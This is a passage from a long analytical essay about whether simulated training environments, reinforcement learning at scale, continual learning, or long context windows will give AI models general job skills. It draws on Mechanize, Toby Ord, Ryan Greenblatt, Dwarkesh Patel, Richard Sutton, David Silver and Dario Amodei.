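Barnett and colleagues round this up to 10,000, because nobody knows how often future runs will repeat each task. For comparison, they estimate that people would have needed tens of thousands of years to write the text that GPT-3 trained on, and that making the game GTA V took about 10,000 years of combined work.

They propose drawing tasks from existing software. In replication training, the model gets a detailed specification of a program and has to write one that behaves identically, which is checked against the original. The first targets would be simple encryption tools, followed by websites, professional software and games. Long replication tasks also reward habits that models in 2025 often lacked, such as following instructions exactly, noticing earlier mistakes and not stopping when the work only looks finished.

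This deals with the shortage of graders, but only for software. Cirrus Sleep has no existing payroll decision for a model to copy unless someone who knows payroll works one out. Barnett and colleagues admit that good tests still take a lot of engineering and that programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly. They also doubt that replication training would automate all labour, because a model might complete a complex software project from a precise design and still be poor at management, or at planning outside software. They hope it will lead to some later method. Their forecast is therefore narrower than the comparison with GPT-3 suggests, since GPT-3's range was not limited to one field.

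### What Mechanize did next

Two months later, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued for fewer and better tasks. They expected a typical attempt to use half a million tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts cost $480, and using the task five times gives Mechanize's figure of $2,400 for computing. They argued that a laboratory that spends so much on computing shouldn't train on a $100 task. They also warned that tasks produced in bulk by a program tend to be less varied and less informative. They predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, but the usual range Barber and Denain reported in early 2026 was still $200 to $2,000.

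This seems to conflict with the June essay, which called for an enormous increase in volume. The two fit together if the tasks are long. A thousand times DeepSeek's supply is about 50 million hours of human work, and the number of tasks that make it up depends on their length:

| Human time per task | Tasks needed | Cost at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 600 million | $1.2 trillion |
| 1 hour | 50 million | $100 billion |
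| 1 working week (40 hours) | 1.25 million | $2.5 billion |
| 1 working month (160 hours) | about 310,000 | about $625 million |

Using one price for every row is unrealistic, because nobody would pay $2,000 for a five-minute problem and a month-long one might cost far more. Even at $20,000 per problem, the last row would cost about $6 billion, which the largest laboratories could perhaps afford together or over several years. But with month-long problems, the model practises on fewer different things and may get only one score for a month's worth of work.

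Making the tasks also takes engineers' time. Mechanize's undated recruitment page, *What working at Mechanize is like*, describes one engineer spending about a week on a typical task. Coding agents write most of the code, and the engineer spends most of the week repairing the grader, which may be unfair, incomplete or wrong. At that rate, 310,000 tasks would occupy 6,000 engineers for a year, and Mechanize employs about 35 people. The company already automates part of the process and expects to automate more.

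Mechanize's other 2025 essays cover different topics. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that simple labelling by low-paid workers no longer teaches models much. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) present the full automation of jobs as inevitable, and in November they answered critics who think their work endangers the world. A May 2026 copy of the company's website gives the automation of all valuable work as a long-term goal and software engineering as the current focus. It lists Douglas and Patel among the investors, so Douglas had a financial as well as a professional interest in the environment business.

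### Amodei on GPT-1 and GPT-2

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also claims that practice on many simulated jobs produces general skill, but unlike Mechanize, he doesn't limit the claim to software. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel pointed out to him that some companies do nothing but teach models to use Slack or a particular programming interface. Patel asked why anyone would need such companies if models will soon learn new things as they go.

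Amodei answered that the aim is "not to teach the model every possible skill", and he compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 trained on around a billion words from a narrow range of literary text, mostly fan fiction as he remembered it. Getting better at predicting that text did little to improve its predictions of other kinds of text. GPT-2 began to generalise when it was trained on a much broader range of text, from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern with a rough linear regression, although nobody had taught it to.

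He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change. It started with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. On this view, a simulated Slack matters for the same reason any one web page did in GPT-2's training. It is one of a great many varied examples the model needs, though the model could do without that particular one.

Patel also raised an objection that he associated with the AI researcher Rich Sutton, which is that a system with a real ability to learn wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of special practice to use Excel. Amodei accepted that there is a puzzle here, since models train on trillions of words and no person ever hears that many. His guess was that it doesn't matter. People inherit a great deal from evolution while a model starts from random numbers, so he would place training somewhere between evolution and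 a person's own learning. (He also relies on what models learn from long inputs, which belongs to the middle course between the two sides.)

He was less certain about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He told Patel that skill was already carrying over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no measurements. Anthropic sells the resulting models, and it can judge better than outsiders whether he is right.

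### Text was already there

Training environments have to be built, whereas GPT-2's developers could collect text that millions of people had already written for their own reasons. OpenAI had to buy its hundreds of copied websites, and each still needed tasks and graders. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a 2026 overview by jxzhangjhu, notes that agent benchmarks usually contain between a few dozen and a few hundred tasks written by hand. That is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one, so the researchers covered in the overview try to generate environments automatically.

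The shortage also affects variety. Vendors build tasks that laboratories will buy and a grader can score, which still favours software. Web pages weren't chosen for ease of grading, so they included complaints about landlords as well as computer manuals. Ten thousand coding tasks may differ in every technical detail and still be closer in variety to the fan fiction used to train GPT-1 than to the web pages used to train GPT-2.

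Pretraining on text also provides much more feedback per token than a pass-or-fail grade at the end of an attempt, because the model's prediction is scored at every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model can learn at most 16 bits from one token early in pretraining, and at most a few bits later, when most tokens are fairly predictable. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) A pass-or-fail grade gives at most one bit for the whole attempt. If the attempt took 100,000 tokens, which Erdil and colleagues thought normal for leading tasks in 2025, that is at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit per token.

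A bit of information about whether the model did its job is probably worth more than a bit about the next word of a forum post. The model also starts its practice with everything it learned in pretraining, so it doesn't have to learn from the environment what a spreadsheet is. Such sparse feedback might add new abilities, or it might only make a model use its existing ones more reliably. Patel brought up a paper from Tsinghua University in which a model that had only been pretrained solved as many problems, given enough tries, as one that had also been through reinforcement learning. Douglas replied that the models in that paper had probably had little reinforcement learning compared with their pretraining. He said DeepMind's chess and Go systems had surpassed human play through practice alone, so the method itself doesn't prevent a model from gaining new knowledge. By 2026, Epoch AI's researchers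 were also reporting that reinforcement learning had made it possible for models to do some tasks that earlier models couldn't do in any number of tries.

So the analogy gives a reason to expect some general skill from varied practice. It doesn't show how much practice is enough, and adding variety to the environments costs money.

### Ord on the price of more practice

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that laboratories can afford much more reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he compared two ways to improve a model. Developers can train it with more reinforcement learning, or they can let it reason at greater length by giving it more inference, the computing it uses while it answers.

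He started from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME problems, a hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is roughly half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% through training would take twice as many tenfold steps, or 10,000 times the computing. The training graph for a later model, o3, shows a rise from 26% to 88% over about that range. (His rounded figures strictly give about 4,000 for o1 and 7,000 for o3, which doesn't change the argument.)

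Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining. Ord cites estimates that 1,000 times more inference has a similar effect. He doubles those three tenfold increases to six and concludes that one such step would take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning.

Early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because laboratories had been spending almost nothing on it. Suppose it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining. Spending ten times as much on it raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, an increase of about 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, which is 5.5 times higher. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. A millionfold increase from there would require a million data centres the size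 of xAI's, which has 200,000 chips.

By Ord's figures, one GPT-sized jump takes six tenfold increases, and the thousandfold increase that Mechanize wanted amounts to only three. Mechanize's forecast therefore depends on variety in the training tasks producing gains that more computing on mathematics problems doesn't. Ord's graphs can't show whether it would, because they measure performance in a mathematics competition, not on work unlike the model's training.

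Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives other reasons for caution. Ord had to estimate the slope from a few points on graphs, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. In one study with much smaller runs, a newer training algorithm improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. Better and more varied environments have probably also helped, and since o3, laboratories have put much of their effort into new subjects rather than further progress in mathematics. If the slope were doubled, Ord's factor of a million would fall to a thousand, and Mechanize's increase would be worth a whole GPT-sized jump.

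Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. This makes long reasoning more affordable, though it doesn't make training more general.

### Greenblatt and the trend

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, published in September 2025 by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works, Ryan Greenblatt disputed the view that AI would leap ahead once laboratories replaced poor training environments with good ones. He expected better environments to drive a substantial part of future progress. But they had also driven part of past progress, so forecasts that extended the existing trend already included their effect. Each improvement feels like a breakthrough inside a company, but together they produce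 the steady trend that outsiders see.

The obvious reply is that companies had only just begun to take environments seriously. Greenblatt answered that the extra effort would come out of other work that was nearly as useful. He responded to the idea that models would soon build their own environments by arguing that they would first help people build mediocre ones, so the effect should grow gradually. He didn't see money as an obstacle, since $1 billion would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each.

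In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he reported that several new models had exceeded his forecast, and he roughly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to just under 30%. The models exceeded his forecast most on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. As of 1 March 2026, he estimated that models could complete half of such tasks even when the work would take a person between a month and several years. In his own tests on two large projects, AI agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work, although the code was poor.

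Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds that progress has sped up on three of four measures. Models trained to reason, which depend heavily on reinforcement learning, improved two to three times faster than other models. This counts against the idea that practice brings little, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from better environments, more computing or longer reasoning. Greenblatt expected laboratories to put much more computing into training in 2026, probably mostly into pretraining, and he expected large returns from it. That would fit Ord's view that practice was getting expensive, but it conflicts with Ord's remark that the gains from larger pretraining had stalled.

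Redwood Research's follow-up gives Mechanize some support. It describes models as especially good at replicating existing software, the kind of practice Mechanize had proposed. This may be because laboratories have trained models on a lot of it, but Greenblatt emphasises that a model copying a program can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until everything passes.

The same follow-up gives less reason to expect general skill. Greenblatt had expected models to complete easily checked software tasks about four times as long as those they could complete in the test set of METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can do. He revised that figure to around twenty times. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, models did worse than on METR's. His explanation is that a model's judgement, meaning its ability to make sensible decisions when the answer isn't obvious,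 comes mostly from pretraining or from practice in the same field, and doesn't currently carry over well to other fields. This is one researcher's impression, not a controlled test of transfer. If he is right, a model that can rebuild a payroll program from its specification may still need practice in payroll before anyone lets it decide what Dana is owed.

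## The case that jobs must be learned on the job

Greenblatt believes that a model's judgment carries over poorly from one field to another. If so, a laboratory can buy simulated practice in more fields, such as payroll. Dwarkesh Patel thinks the need to do this is a bad sign, because people don't practice with every program they might ever use before they're hired. In his view, a model that has to do so lacks the ability to learn on the job, which is what makes people worth employing.

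### Patel's dilemma

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, aims his argument at people who expect human-level AI within a few years and are also enthusiastic about training environments. It has four steps:

1. Either AI models will soon learn at work on their own, as people do, or they won't.
2. If they will, training them beforehand to use a web browser or Excel is pointless, because they could pick that up at work.
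3. If they won't, human-level AI isn't near, because most jobs depend on skills and context that people learn while doing them.
4. So it makes no sense to expect human-level AI soon and also to put great hopes in training environments.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps, but it is narrower than it sounds. Someone can accept it and still think environments are an excellent business, if they also think human-level AI is far off. Patel's standard for human-level AI is also high. He suggests a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, so a model that does most of the tasks in most jobs but can't be left in charge of one doesn't qualify.

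### Macrophages on one laboratory's slides

Patel supports the claim that jobs depend on local learning by describing a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist expected AI to take a long time. When the others asked what it would struggle with, she said her recent work involved deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like them. The AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it.

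Both of them were probably right. With enough labelled slides, a model could learn what macrophages look like when the biologist's laboratory prepares them. But somebody would have to collect the labels, train the model and check it, and by next week she would have another small problem just as specific to her laboratory. Patel thinks people are valuable because employers don't have to build a training pipeline for every small part of a job. A single task usually costs at least $200, so buying one for each of ten such problems a day would cost at least $2,000, and one task is far too little to train on.

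He goes further and claims that no predefined set of skills could automate even one job, because workers do about a hundred things a day that need judgment or local knowledge, and these change from day to day. His anecdote can't support a claim that broad, and the claim also depends on what counts as a skill. A laboratory could train a model in advance to search old emails, ask the manager and write down the answer, and a model that did this well could handle many local problems it had never seen.

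Much of this argument draws on Patel's experience as an employer. In June 2025, Patel (2025) wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and picking out clips. He rated their work five out of ten, which impressed him, but he couldn't get them to improve with practice as his human editors had. He compared refining a model's instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. No child would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. The comparison works best for skills that are hard to put into words. A note would be enough to pass on the owner's promise to pay the haulier immediately, because the promise fits into one sentence.

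His December essay adds an example from robotics. People need very little training to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. Developers still have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry, because the software can't learn as fast as a human operator.

### Sutton and the big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main methods of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, makes a theoretical argument for the same view. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that people become useful at work by encountering the particulars of their part of the world, which nobody could have taught them in advance. For example, a model may know what people like on average but still have to learn what a particular client likes.

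Sutton also objects to language models in general, because they learn to predict what a person would say and so, in normal use, can't tell whether they said the right thing. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that leads to reward. His objection is weaker against simulated workplaces, where the model's actions change the records and a grader scores the result. When Patel mentioned that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that the empirical world was different because an agent has to learn what its actions lead to. So the disagreement about simulated offices is about how much of the real world a simulation can contain.

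Sutton's answer is the big world hypothesis, which he and his former student Khurram Javed set out in a 2024 paper. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Two equally complex systems can't hold complete models of each other, so every agent has to rely on a rough approximation of the world. The most useful approximation depends on where the agent is, and the agent can't know in advance where that will be, so it has to keep learning.

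A toy example shows why a fixed approximation does badly. There are 10,000 firms, each with 100 private arrangements like the one with the haulier, and an agent that can remember only 100 arrangements. If the agent fills its memory before starting work, it holds 100 of the million arrangements, and will know an average of 0.01 arrangements at a randomly chosen firm. If it starts with an empty memory and learns on the job, it can learn all 100 of its firm's arrangements and replace them when it changes jobs.

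However, today's models have plenty of room for such facts. At 30 words each, a million arrangements would total 30 million words, a tiny amount compared with the trillions that models train on. Information about the haulier is missing from a model because nobody wrote the promise down where a laboratory could collect it, and the owner might make another one after the model's release. A larger model wouldn't solve this, because the shortage is of information rather than memory. But the problem affects only private or new facts.

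Some researchers have tried to make the hypothesis more precise. Earlier versions explicitly limited the agent's capacity, which *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) criticises as potentially ad hoc. It instead treats the agent as part of the world it is learning about, which constrains the agent whatever its capacity. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) adds that designers can't foresee how the agent's own design may have to change, for instance if computing gets cheaper during its lifetime.

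*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) calls for artificial worlds in which more capacity always helps an agent and even the best finite agent never stops learning. In current simulated workplaces, by contrast, a model has nothing left to learn once it solves every task on every attempt. Researchers would have to deliberately build endless novelty into a big world simulator, so experiments in it could show which agents cope best with a big world, but not whether a real job such as accounting is one.

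In the podcast, Sonya Huang of Sequoia objected that newer self-driving car companies had trained their systems mostly in simulation, apparently with success. Javed replied that many engineers must have worked on those simulations, repeatedly finding differences from real roads and fixing them by hand. He would let the agent build its own simulator and correct it from experience. The same problem arises at Cirrus Sleep, where somebody has to notice that the copied personnel system doesn't update Dana's leave. Finding and fixing these differences takes a lot of work, but the cars show that simulation can still be useful.

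Javed told Sequoia Capital that laboratories can train models in advance as much as they want, and that the big disagreement is about not letting models learn afterwards. So a person can accept the big world hypothesis without agreeing with Patel that advance training would be pointless. Sutton and Javed also have a commercial interest in the question, because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning.

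### Learning from consequences

Sutton made a broader case with David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). The paper describes three eras of AI. In the era of simulation, programs mastered games such as chess and Go by playing them. In the era of human data, language models learned from text that people had written. In the coming era of experience, the paper predicts, agents will learn mainly from what happens when they act. Silver and Sutton say that the game-playing systems never moved from simulated problems, which have one exact reward, to real problems, which have many vague rewards.

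Silver and Sutton want an agent to have a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas current systems usually start afresh with each conversation. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep over many months and adjust its advice. They also want "grounded" rewards, which come from measured consequences, such as a drop in the user's resting heart rate. An expert who reads the assistant's advice and approves it is judging it before anyone knows whether it works. Silver and Sutton argue that relying on expert judgments limits performance, because a model can't discover a better method that the expert doesn't appreciate.

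By this standard, the marking scheme for the email to Dana is a judgment made in advance. Its author had to guess what would make a good email, while the real Dana might write back to say that she didn't understand the sum. But consequences can also mislead. If she doesn't reply, she may be satisfied, or she may have lost access to her email when she left. If the payment was too high, she might be very pleased with it. Silver and Sutton propose using feedback from the user to adjust which signals count as reward, which means someone still has to notice the overpayment.

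Silver and Sutton's main example of success, the mathematics program AlphaProof, learned in a training environment rather than on the job. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with software that checks proofs. It then reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This worked because a proof checker is exact, so a proof that passes in training would pass anywhere. Their use of "experience" therefore includes practice in a training environment, provided that the environment is accurate.

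In a footnote, they also define learning broadly, so that an agent can adapt "by any means", including in-context learning from feedback. That doesn't fit well with Sutton's reply in the Sequoia podcast when Huang mentioned that chat assistants save memories about her. He said that the assistants' weights never change. If an agent can adapt by any means, then the big-world argument shows that models need to learn during deployment in this broad sense, and saved notes might be enough.

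These ideas have attracted investors. Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, and the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) puts the company's first funding round at a reported $1 billion or so.

### Whether advance training would be pointless

Even if models could learn any job at work, training them beforehand might be cheaper, since a laboratory can teach a skill once and copy it to every user. Patel accepts this argument for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. That is a good reason to think models need to learn at work, but advance training can still help with tools such as Excel, which works the same way in every company and is one of Patel's own examples of a skill that laboratories train in advance.

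Sutton told Patel that if one AI could learn about the world and others could start from a copy, it would be "a huge savings". He meant knowledge gained through experience, but copying works just as well for skills learned in a simulated office. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Patel quotes on a related point, notes that highly skilled, experienced immigrants fit into a new economy immediately, and he expects human-level AI to do the same. These immigrants can start quickly because they already know their trades and only have to learn what is different.

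Practice in advance might also be how models become good at learning. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel suggested giving a model a tool for training its own weights on examples, then using reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems too long to fit in its input. At Cirrus Sleep, this might mean simulating a whole year. In January the owner mentions a promise to a haulier, and in September the haulier's invoice arrives, long after the January messages have dropped out of the model's input. Attempts in which the model had trained itself on the promise would score higher, so the next update would make it more likely to store such details. If every simulated company had different promises, the model couldn't succeed by memorising them during training and would have to get better at learning them.

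Patel called himself agnostic about such methods, but he wouldn't be surprised if they basically reproduced continual learning. He pointed out that in-context learning had also emerged without anyone training for it directly. If these methods do reproduce continual learning, a laboratory that expects models to soon learn on the job has a strong reason to buy simulated companies. This fits the hope of Amodei and Mechanize that varied practice will produce general skill, but it wouldn't justify environments that reset after each task, because they give the model no reason to remember anything for the next one. The claim could be tested by checking whether models with more varied practice need fewer corrections to learn an unfamiliar job after release.

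The dilemma also allows only two cases, that models will soon learn on the job or that they won't, but Patel himself expects the ability to develop gradually. In December 2025 he predicted that laboratories would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that the human-level version might take another five to ten years. In the meantime, models would learn some things on the job and need advance training for the rest.

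### What the spending shows

Patel also argues that if laboratories pay to teach models a consultant's PowerPoint skills, they must expect those models to remain poor at generalising and at learning on the job. Some people defend training environments as a route to an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel replies that automating AI research does not require teaching a model PowerPoint skills.

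The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, draws a similar conclusion. He compares today's training to expert systems, older AI programs in which developers wrote specialists' rules directly into code. Now laboratories pay specialists to write out examples of their reasoning for models to imitate. Millidge thinks the amount of effort this takes suggests that models still lack the core ability to learn, and this made him expect human-level AI slightly later.

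A small adjustment seems right, because buying environments makes sense under many beliefs about when models will learn on the job. The example company with 500 tasks cost about $2.1 million, including computing. If it brought in an extra $3 million a year (an invented figure) until models could learn the same skills at work, it would pay for itself in about eight months. A laboratory certain that models would learn on the job in two years would still buy it, and would come out almost $4 million ahead. A laboratory that saw a 50% chance of the purchase becoming worthless immediately and a 50% chance of it lasting two years would also buy it, since the expected income is $3 million. Only a laboratory that expected such learning within a few months would have a clear reason not to buy.

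The purchases have other possible explanations too. Amodei says the aim is general skill, and customers who want slides will pay for a model that makes good ones, whether or not that contributes to AI research. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the big laboratories are too locked into their products to pursue an approach whose results get worse before they get better. If so, a laboratory's managers could agree with Sutton and still buy environments. The amounts are also modest for these companies, since even the reported $1 billion would be small next to what Anthropic spends on computing. The spending does suggest that laboratories aren't counting on a humanlike learner within months, but few people expected one that soon.

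### Whether human-level AI would then be far off

Two of the replies to Patel's June essay concern how soon models could learn as people do. Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but thought that reinforcement learning could work much like human learning. His best guess was that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. A model could do this too, using comments from colleagues and its own checks. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples to learn the same thing, but he considered these differences of degree and saw progress on both.

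Greenblatt also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would fix Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. He said that something more basic than a failure to learn on the job held models back in most useful work. In mid-2025 they couldn't match what a programmer could do in three hours. He later estimated that by March 2026 they could often do months' worth of easily checked programming. If basic competence no longer limits models in that kind of programming, it should become easier to see how much the inability to learn on the job matters there.

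One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gave a 50% chance that models would learn on the job by the end of 2028, while Patel put the same odds on 2032. The argument for the earlier date was that AI will first become a superhuman programmer and then speed up the research that leads to flexible learning. In his December essay, Patel calls this kind of reasoning "super implausible". People have worked on the problem for most of a century, and he doubts that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve it.

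Inventors can build things with abilities they lack themselves, as programmers did when they wrote chess programs that could beat them. But AI research is also a job, with failed experiments and badly documented code, so Patel's claim about jobs should apply to it. AI research might be an exception, because programs can check much of the work and laboratories keep detailed records of it. If a frozen model could do AI research, human-level AI might be close even though today's models can't learn at work, and that side of the dilemma would fail too.

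Patel also cites the laboratories' revenue, which in December 2025 he put four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. He blamed the gap on missing abilities rather than slow adoption. Anthropic's yearly revenue has since risen about sevenfold, so models can become much more valuable without learning on the job as people do. But if knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, that is still about 900 times what Anthropic takes in at its 2026 pace, and missing abilities could still explain much of that gap.

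His view changed during 2025. In June he expected a huge jump in the value of models once they could learn continually. By December he expected a series of partial advances that rivals would quickly copy, similar to how in-context learning has improved since GPT-3. His forecast dates changed less, from even odds by 2032 to a range of roughly 2031 to 2036. He raised the same objection again when he interviewed Amodei in February 2026.

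In December Patel also predicted diminishing returns from learning at work. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. This seems to contradict his claim that every job is different every day, unless only the lessons about consulting in general run out. A laboratory could then collect most of those lessons once, from real or simulated work, and train every model on them before release, but each consultant would still have to learn its own client's habits on the job.

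## The middle course of context, memory and regular retraining

An AI consultant could learn a client's habits by reading the client's files, without any change to its weights. In the February 2026 interview, Amodei told Patel that a frozen model with broad training and a long enough input might learn most of what a new employee takes months to learn. On this view, a laboratory can't teach a model about Cirrus Sleep's haulier in advance but doesn't need to, because the model will read about him in the firm's records when it starts work there.

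Training would supply the general knowledge and skills for the job. Amodei said that a pretrained model already knows more than he does about Japanese samurai, baseball and electronic filters, and he expects practice on varied tasks to make its skills similarly broad. The model would learn what is specific to a particular workplace in context, which he described as like human learning on the job but "a little weaker and a little short term". He said that a million words of context would take him days or weeks to read. He thought the combination might be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center", his term for a huge number of AI workers as capable as the best human experts, but he wasn't sure. He was more confident that it would get most of the way there and bring in trillions of dollars.

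### The video editor and the codebase

Patel tested this with the example of his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. He asked when a model would be as useful to him as an editor with six months' experience. Amodei answered that the model would look at Patel's old interviews, the history of his edits and what people wrote about the episodes on Twitter. It would also ask Patel and his staff questions. He thought models weren't yet reliable enough at operating a computer to do this. He recalled that their scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter.

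Patel didn't think better computer use would be enough, because choosing the best clips from a transcript needs only text. He now rated models at perhaps seven out of ten on that task, but he still couldn't get them to improve. Amodei's list partly answers this, since the model could ask why Patel cut a scene. But the model would have to remember the answer for the next episode, and reading old edits doesn't explain how it would do that.

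Amodei then said that people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel suggested that programming is a special case because the codebase, a program's files, works as an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his view. He argued that if a programmer needs six months to understand a codebase and a model can read it into its input, the model has done in context what people call learning on the job.

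Amodei showed that a good enough record can replace months of familiarisation, but Patel was right to doubt that most jobs have one. A codebase is an unusually trustworthy record because the code is what runs, so only its comments can be out of date about what the program does. A company's payment policy only describes what the staff are supposed to do.

Patel also brought up a 2025 study of experienced developers working on familiar code. They felt faster with AI tools but got about 20% less done. This was a hard test for the tools, because a model had to read the code to learn what the developers already knew. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable. He guessed that coding models were speeding up work overall by 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

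Later figures from Anthropic favour his view. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* (2026) reports that engineers were submitting about five times as many code changes as six months earlier, and notes the researchers' warning that more code isn't necessarily better code. The models also improved during that time, so these figures can't show how much of the gain came from reading the codebase.

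### Making the workplace readable

A firm that lacks a good record can start keeping one. The pressure to do so is strong at Anthropic, where agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked in August 2026. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company's report, which describes work in unlogged meetings and direct messages as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged".

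The columnist Sarah O'Connor explains in *هل نريد حقاً أن تقف الآلات وراء ظهورنا في العمل؟* ("Do we really want machines standing behind our backs at work?") that private conversations leave the agents without up-to-date context. She retells a case from the report in which a months-old document about Claude merchandise named an employee whose responsibilities had since changed. Agents kept sending him requests for T-shirts and mugs.

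A human colleague would probably have stopped after he explained once. An agent that starts each session afresh and reads the same document will make the same mistake again, and so will every other agent that does. The error is easy to fix once somebody knows its source, because correcting the one document corrects all the agents. But somebody has to notice the problem, and the person receiving the requests may not know which document is causing it.

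Shopify has moved in the same direction with River, an agent that works in its Slack channels. According to O'Connor, River only helps people in open channels. Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, compares this to a training workshop, because employees learn to use the agent by watching one another. Search Engine Journal's *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (2026) reports his estimate that up to half of the code changes submitted at Shopify start from chat conversations.

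Slack's product chief, Jaime DeLanghe, makes a similar case for open channels in Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*. She joined Slack in 2017 hoping to turn office conversation into knowledge that the whole company could use. But Slack's own research found that messages piled up while people kept explaining the same things to each other, according to ITmedia's *「DMに逃げる理由は秘密保持ではない」 人とAIエージェントの“最強チーム”を作るベストプラクティス* (2026), a Japanese account of the post. Anthropic argues that agents can now do the sorting that people never had time for. It sells such an agent, so its optimism is unsurprising, but Slack's research suggests that even a complete archive can be hard to use.

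More recording would weaken Patel's objection, because it would give other jobs something closer to a codebase. But O'Connor cites the researcher Ethan Bernstein, who studied open workplaces and found that too much transparency made people hold back and experiment less. She expects private conversations to continue anyway, so the agents' picture of the company would gradually become less accurate. For example, if Cirrus Sleep's owner renews his promise to the haulier in the car park, the agents' otherwise thorough record of the firm will omit it.

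Anthropic is also an unusual employer because its staff build the product. The report rests on internal data and 17 interviews, and NDTV notes that it describes many of the company's practices as unlikely to work in the rest of the economy.

### Long input

Once a record exists, a model can use it in several ways, which differ mainly in how long the effects last and who benefits.

| Method | What it keeps | For how long | Who benefits |
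|---|---|---|---|
| Long input | The files supplied and any corrections so far | One session | The person using that session |
| Saved notes and retrieval | Written facts, corrections and procedures | Until somebody changes or deletes them | Everyone whose agent may read them |
| Fine-tuning for one customer | Habits found in that customer's examples | Until the customer changes to another model | That customer |
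| Periodic retraining | Patterns common to many users | Usually into later versions | All customers, from the next version |

The simplest method is to put the records into the model's input. This works immediately and needs no training, but a firm soon produces more text than will fit. Suppose Cirrus Sleep has 50 employees who each produce 2,000 words a working day in messages and recorded meetings. In a year of 250 working days, they would produce 25 million words, or about 33 million tokens. A million-token context window would hold less than two weeks of it.

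Patel asked how models would ever hold six months of experience, which he thought might take 10 million or 100 million tokens. He said that context limits had grown quickly until 2023 and had stayed in roughly the same range since, and that users found models worse at taking everything into account when the input was very long. His claim about the limits was too strong, since several models already accepted a million tokens or more. The problem with long inputs is harder to dismiss, because it is easier for a model to accept a long document than to use a detail deep inside it.

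Amodei called this an engineering problem. A laboratory has to train the model on long inputs, and then it has to serve them to customers, which takes a lot of memory. For every token it has read, a model stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, that it consults when it produces later tokens. Take a model with 80 layers that stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer, at two bytes a number:

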